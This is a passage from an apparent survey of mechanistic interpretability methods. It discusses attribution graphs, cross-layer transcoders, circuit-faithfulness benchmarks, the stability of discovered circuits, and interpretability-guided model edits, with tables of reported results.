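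The test covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not mean that the replacement fails on half of all text. Easier or narrower prompts can give much higher agreement. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for transcoders in a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on prompts from the task under study.

Two other scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and not errors. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or input tokens, weighted by influence. (It is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit defined earlier, and here higher is better.) The replacement score is the share of influence that travels all the way from the input tokens to the output without starting at an error. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for pruned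 graphs:

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Shorter paths probably explain much of the CLT's advantage on the replacement score. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features, a two-step path retains 64% of the influence and a four-step path retains 41%. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B in *CLT-Forge*, their paper on an open-source library for training CLTs.

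CLTs are not always better at imitating the network. In Ameisen and colleagues' language model, they matched more predictions than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. But Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, found almost no difference in an image classifier. They replaced all 12 MLPs, either for every token or only for the summary token that the model uses to classify the image. The table gives the accuracy in percent:

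| Image set | Original | Per-layer, all tokens | Cross-layer, all tokens | Per-layer, summary token | Cross-layer, summary token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 | 61.40 | 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 | 80.46 | 80.86 |

CLTs were slightly worse when they replaced the MLPs for all tokens and slightly better when they replaced them only for the summary token. At least in this model, the reason to choose a CLT is its simpler graph rather than a more accurate replacement.

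### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are errors, so the graph can't show what activated the refusal features.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't show why a head attended to a token, only what information the head moved. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it recognised 1945 as the right answer.

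A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. An ordinary attribution graph contains only active features, so it doesn't show this suppression. To find it, the researchers compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin".

### Checking the graph on the original model

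The local replacement model may work differently from the original, so Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. They choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLPs there would output with the feature changed, and hold those outputs fixed while the later layers respond. Subtracting the feature at every layer during the run could remove its effect more than once, as with crosscoder features.

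In one test, Haiku calculates 36 + 59. The graph has one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, which supports the view that the two sets of paths are separate.

More systematically, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the ablation. Influence on the output, which adds up the paths, also predicted changes in the model's output better than direct edges alone.

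These tests are less demanding than they look. The researchers froze attention in the original model too, so a direct edge, which describes a linear effect through fixed weights, is almost certain to pass. The more meaningful test is whether effects continue along the path as predicted, and this agreement worsens with distance. One layer after a change, the responses of the local replacement model and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over later layers. In the case studies, the researchers also usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer range with the largest effect.

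In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran a stricter test without freezing attention. They automatically grouped features by how the features responded to several related prompts. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method put 458 of the 1,182 features in Gemma-2-2B's graph into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". They then tried to change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's by suppressing the groups for the first state and amplifying those for the second.

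This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Matched random features succeeded in 0.7% of cases, and features chosen by their influence in the graph succeeded in 4.2%. The success rate was lower on some other tasks, down to 18.9% for naming painters. The figures also count the best result over several combinations of groups and a search for the right strength. Even so, the most influential features were clearly not the ones that best control the answer. Many of them may be needed to answer any question of this form.

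### Graphs without a replacement dictionary

Training a CLT takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 processor for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. They say that per-layer transcoders or even plain neurons can replace the CLT and still give useful insights. Other researchers have found ways to build graphs of direct effects from the original network's own parts.

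Neurons are the simplest nodes to use. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues built for Llama-3.1-8B need no trained dictionary and have no error nodes. To make the edges linear, they freeze the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's activation function during the backward pass. They also stop gradients at the MLPs between the two neurons an edge connects, which gives the direct edges that worked better in the tests described earlier.

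The 23 neurons picked out for the Dallas question were tested by sorting them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activations of each group. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of a set of 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state. Neurons can therefore support the same kind of explanation as CLT features, but the attention patterns are still frozen.

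Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, address this gap with a graph of whole attention heads and MLPs. Their method passes credit backwards from the output and divides each head's share equally among its query, key and value. The query and key together determine where the head attends, and the value is the information it copies. On the task with two names in GPT-2 small, the method correctly found that certain heads influence the name movers through the name movers' queries. These heads had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the queries and 10 among the inputs to the keys.

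Credit in this graph still differs from causal effect. Components in layer 0 received a lot of credit on every prompt. When Chen and colleagues switched to matched prompts without the task, the published circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared much less often among the important inputs, while layer 0 barely changed. Comparing the two kinds of prompt helps separate components that serve the task from those that are always active.

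Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part, or subcomponent, reads one direction v from its input and writes one direction u. Its activation on an input x is v · x. The parts are trained so that only a few are needed on any input, and the others can be ablated in any combination without changing the output. The parts and a remainder term add up exactly to the original weights.

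The direct effect of a source s on a target t is then approximately

(∂aₜ/∂aₛ)* · aₛ · gₛ

where gₛ measures how necessary the source is on this input, and the asterisk means that the calculation stops gradients at every other subcomponent. In the two-layer network, the ordinary derivative of the output with respect to a is 3. With the gradient stopped at b it is 1, which is the direct effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". One path in the graph carries gender information from "princess" to the next token through the last layer's attention. Ablating one subcomponent on this path changes the top prediction to "his". The attention queries and keys are also subcomponents, so the graph can show why the model attends to a token. But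 the derivatives describe only small changes around one input and can be misleading where attention is already close to its maximum.

The researchers pruned the graph in two ways. The simpler method looked for a small set of subcomponents that could produce "her" with all the others removed. The stricter method also required the prediction to survive when an adversary partially ablated the others so as to do the most damage. These are the resulting probabilities of "her":

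| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Others ablated adversarially |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-part graph is easy to read, and with everything else removed it predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does. But it leaves out parts that suppress competing predictions, so it stops predicting "her" when those predictions are partly active. The larger graph is much more robust but still incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the circuit literature, where researchers usually prune a graph to the parts that are enough to produce the answer.

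## Testing a multi-layer map

A merged ranking or a circuit can look convincing and still be wrong. Three kinds of test can expose errors, and a map can pass one and fail the other two. A behavioural test ablates everything outside the map and checks whether the model still performs the task. A stability test repeats the whole search with new prompts or settings and checks whether it produces the same map. A test of use edits the model and checks whether its behaviour changes as the map predicts.

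### Faithfulness at many sizes

The faithfulness of a single circuit depends on where the researcher cuts the ranking. To remove this choice, *MIB* tests each method at ten sizes, from circuits with 0.1% of the network's edges to the full network. If f is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges, the benchmark computes two areas:

CPR = ∫ f dk, for k from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, for k from 0 to 1

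The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when small circuits perform well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when circuits perform the same as the full model, and its best value is 0. The two metrics differ when a circuit omits components that work against the right answer. If the omission raises the circuit's faithfulness to 1.2, this counts as a gain in CPR and an error of 0.2 in CMD.

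The benchmark also includes a small model trained to solve the task with two names through a circuit that its creators specified. Because the true edges are known, it can measure the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one (the AUROC), for which guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the CMD for three combinations of model and task, followed by the AUROC for the known circuit:

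| Method | Replacement value | GPT-2 small, two names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, two names | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | none | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact ablation of each edge | counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, edges | counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, edges | mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
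| Attribution patching, edges | optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs, edges | counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients over activations, edges | counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | counterfactual | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask, edges | counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | none | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

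Circuits built from whole nodes do poorly on CMD, probably because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges.

Exact ablation has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but does badly on Qwen, and on the known circuit it usually ranks true edges below false ones. *MIB* suggests this is because exact ablation is so slow that the researchers used fewer examples, and because scoring each edge alone may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together. The small sample can't be the whole explanation, because it would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it.

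On GPT-2 small, counterfactual ablation gives a far better CMD than mean ablation but is slightly worse at finding the known circuit. The benchmark evaluates every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favours methods that also search with it. Information flow routes, which connect components whose vectors are similar and use no ablation, have a poor CMD. Yet they find the true edges as well as integrated gradients over inputs, the method that *MIB* rates best overall. These results come from only one small model, but they show that a method can find faithful circuits without being especially good at finding the true edges.

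CMD also gives little weight to circuits small enough to read. Half of the area comes from circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, and only 1% comes from circuits with less than 1% of them. If a method's circuits failed completely up to 1% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 2% onwards, its CMD would be only about 0.015.

A separate track of the benchmark tests the choice of units. The researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, looks for the units that represent one of its variables, and replaces those units' values with their values from another input. The score is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's prediction. For the variable that holds the answer to easy science questions, a learned selection of raw vector dimensions in Gemma-2-2B scored 82% on average over layers, while the same procedure with SAE features scored 70%. In Llama-3.1-8B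 the figures were 85% and 74%. These results give no reason to expect a more accurate map from SAE features, though the features may be easier to read.

### Removing connections between layers

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, test how many connections a map needs between the SAE features of two layers:

1. Use integrated gradients to estimate how strongly each earlier feature affects each later one, and rank these connections.
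2. Keep the top n connections. Recompute each later feature with all the earlier features it has no connection to set to zero.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the altered model's output and the original's.
4. Repeat for other values of n and take the area under the curve.

A small area means a few connections are enough. The divergence includes damage from the SAE errors, so better reconstruction can also lower the score.

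Fillingham and colleagues used the benchmark to evaluate staircase SAEs, which are meant to reduce the near-copies described earlier. Each layer's dictionary contains the features of all earlier layers plus new ones, so a feature that carries over from one layer to the next can keep its number. Between 55% and 75% of the features active at a layer were first introduced at earlier layers.

The benchmark reports the area itself (the absolute score) and the area divided by the number of possible connections (the relative score). The table compares staircase SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs in a four-layer toy model. The second column follows from the sizes of the dictionaries, and a positive change is a worse score:

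| Layer | Possible connections, as a multiple of TopK | Change in absolute score | Change in relative score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | −7% | −53% |
| 1 | 6 | +65% | −73% |
| 2 | 12 | +107% | −83% |
| 3 | 20 | +126% | −89% |

In the last three layers, the relative score improves only because the larger dictionaries have more possible connections to divide by. Across the MLP parts alone, the staircase design also improved the total absolute score by 19%, which is better evidence for the design. On GPT-2 small, the relative score improved by 38.7%, but the dictionary's growth affects that figure too. The absolute score matters more to someone who has to read the graph.

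### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Benchmarks like these assume that a more faithful circuit is a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, argue that this assumption can be false. Ablating everything outside a circuit gives the remaining components inputs they would not receive in the intact network. They call this change in inputs context distortion. A circuit may then score well because it copes with the replacement values, even if the model doesn't normally work that way.

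To test this, they compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output distribution was to the full model's on one set of prompts. They measured behaviour by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on other prompts, always with resample ablation. (For one task, they counted correct answers instead.) A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness behaves worse. These are the misranking rates for circuits that four search methods found in pretrained language models:

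| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Step-by-step pruning (ACDC) | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With resample ablation, when faithfulness ranked the wrong circuit higher, that circuit behaved only one or two percentage points worse on average. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because two circuits can give the same top answer but differ in how closely they match the full distribution. The measure of behaviour also relies on ablation, so it doesn't show the mechanism directly. The resampling figures are mainly evidence that faithfulness is a poor guide to small differences between circuits.

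The models with known circuits provide stronger evidence. Geng and colleagues compared each true circuit with altered copies of the same size. Zero ablation in one model gave the worse circuit a higher faithfulness score in 72% of comparisons, and that circuit agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often on average than the better one. With resample ablation, such errors occurred in at most 9.3% of comparisons in any of the ten models, and the average drop in agreement was under half a percentage point. The severity of the problem therefore depends heavily on the replacement value.

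They also tested whether context distortion causes the misrankings. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections of connections per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. With so many attempts, some reversals could be luck, and running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how many. Still, the high success rate makes it likely that the replaced inputs contribute to the misrankings.

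The argument undermines the behavioural test. It also applies to *MIB*, since CPR and CMD are both computed from faithfulness under ablation. Stable results don't rule out this problem, because a search with a biased objective can return the same wrong circuit every time. A test of use is less affected if the researcher edits the intact model, where the other components still run.

### Maps from new data and other settings

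*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks an ablation method down into six choices:

- the size of the units, from whole MLPs to sparse features
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or longer branches
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

The listed options allow 384 combinations, though not all make sense. No two published methods in the comparison make all the same choices, so faithfulness figures from different projects may not measure the same thing.

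The direction of patching can affect how general a circuit seems. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, patched in both directions to study how GPT-Neo-125M recites text from its training data. Circuits that prevent recitation of Wikipedia text also worked on code, emails and web pages, while circuits that cause recitation were more specific to one kind of text.

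Scores vary between prompts even when the method is fixed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on each prompt in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half the mean, and with attribution patching it often exceeded the mean.

The ranking uses scores averaged over prompts, so variation between prompts can affect the order of edges. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Two edges whose true scores differ by 10% would then be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, assuming independent errors.

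Méloux and colleagues next resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and repeated the whole search on each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

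Changing the method had a larger effect. The comparison covered seven versions of the search in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. One version found a circuit of 28 edges that disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts. Another found a circuit of 10 edges that disagreed on 20%. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). They therefore perform almost the same on a behavioural test, although they give almost completely different accounts of the mechanism.

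Many of the circuits in these experiments also matched the full model poorly. Those from the resampled datasets disagreed with it on 44% of inputs on average, and circuits that match it better might be more stable. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it can hide a group of important edges that stays the same while others change.

Some of the variation comes from how contributions are estimated. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaces integrated gradients with the conductance scores described earlier. Suppose the output is a² + 0.9b, where a = x² and b = x, and the input x rises from 0 to 1. Then a contributes 1 to the change in the output, and b contributes 0.9. Integrated gradients over the input give a 0.67 and b 0.9, which reverses their order, while conductance gives the correct values. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance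 always ranks contributions correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches like this. Real networks are not this simple, but in the paper's tests, circuits found with conductance overlapped between samples about as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more, and were similarly faithful.

Better estimates can't remove variation that comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups, so averaging over both would merge two mechanisms into one map.

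Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates has no limit. This result doesn't require such a strong conclusion, since many templates shared just two groups of circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. However, their paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, so the averages for paraphrasing and resampling cover different tasks.

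Two newer methods provide guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on datasets with randomly deleted examples and certifies the components whose status provably can't change under a limited number of edits to the data. It leaves unstable components out of the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires a circuit C to stay close to the full network G for every input in a region, not just on test examples:

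‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ, for every z within a distance ε of a chosen input

Here f is the output, δ is the permitted error, and the components outside the circuit have fixed replacement values. Neither guarantee shows that the map is correct. A stable circuit could still omit the GPT-2 small head that attribution patching ranked far too low in Zhang and Wang's study. The second guarantee also holds only for the chosen replacement values, so context distortion remains possible.

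### Predicting the effect of an edit

In 2024, Marks and colleagues used a feature circuit to change what a classifier relies on, a technique they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier on Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

They found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's decisions and read examples of the text that activates each one. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, most obviously those that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these four groups:

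| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed by their effect on gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed by their effect on gender accuracy | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
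| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edit worked as predicted. The classifier lost most of its sensitivity to gender and became better at recognising professions, so the circuit must have contained most of the features that carried gender information. The success depended on the descriptions of the features as well as their scores. Any two selections of 55 features from the same 67 must share at least 43, yet the human selection gave a worst-group accuracy 13 points higher. This is a strong result for a small model and one pair of professions.

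Laptev and colleagues tested whether their flow graphs help to steer the text that Gemma 2 2B writes. They wanted the model to avoid scientific concepts after a prompt about theoretical physics. They started with ten features on this theme, traced them through the layers, and kept related features whose descriptions still fitted. Then they suppressed the features of one layer, or those of every layer up to a chosen point. They scored the text by

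(1 − presence of the topic) × coherence

Suppressing features at many layers worked better than at a single layer, and both worked better than suppressing only the ten starting features. The graphs therefore included other features that were useful for the edit. Intervening at more layers also makes a larger total change, but Laptev and colleagues tried several strengths, so the larger change alone is less likely to explain the advantage. When they tried to promote a topic instead, the multi-layer method usually strengthened it but could make the text less coherent.

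In an earlier and much less encouraging result, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing added little to predictions of whether an edit would succeed. Causal tracing restores clean activations in a corrupted run, and it had seemed to show where a model stores a fact and so where to edit it. Adding the tracing effect to a prediction based on the edited layer alone explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in edit success. Editing five layers instead of one, to match the number of representations restored in tracing, made little difference.

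One reply is that tracing looks for the layer that supplies a fact, while editing tests whether a layer can change it. Suppose layer 5 writes "Paris" to the residual stream and later layers read it from there. Tracing would identify layer 5, but an edit at layer 8 could replace "Paris" with "Rome" just as effectively as an edit at layer 5. That edit's success would not be evidence against layer 5 as the source.

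The 2023 experiments partly test this reply. In one variant, the edit had to make the model state the fact even when noise obscured the subject, as it does in tracing. Tracing results were most strongly related to edit success in this variant, but they still explained only about 3% of additional variance. A mismatch between the two questions is therefore not enough to explain the result, and a high tracing score is weak evidence about where an edit will work best.

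SHIFT had an easier task in one respect, because it removed features, and ablation scores measure the effect of removal. Those scores don't directly predict the effect of adding or replacing information. Either kind of edit also needs testing on new sentence templates. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a circuit found on one prompt was supposed to promote plural verbs, but patching it on another prompt made the model favour singular ones.
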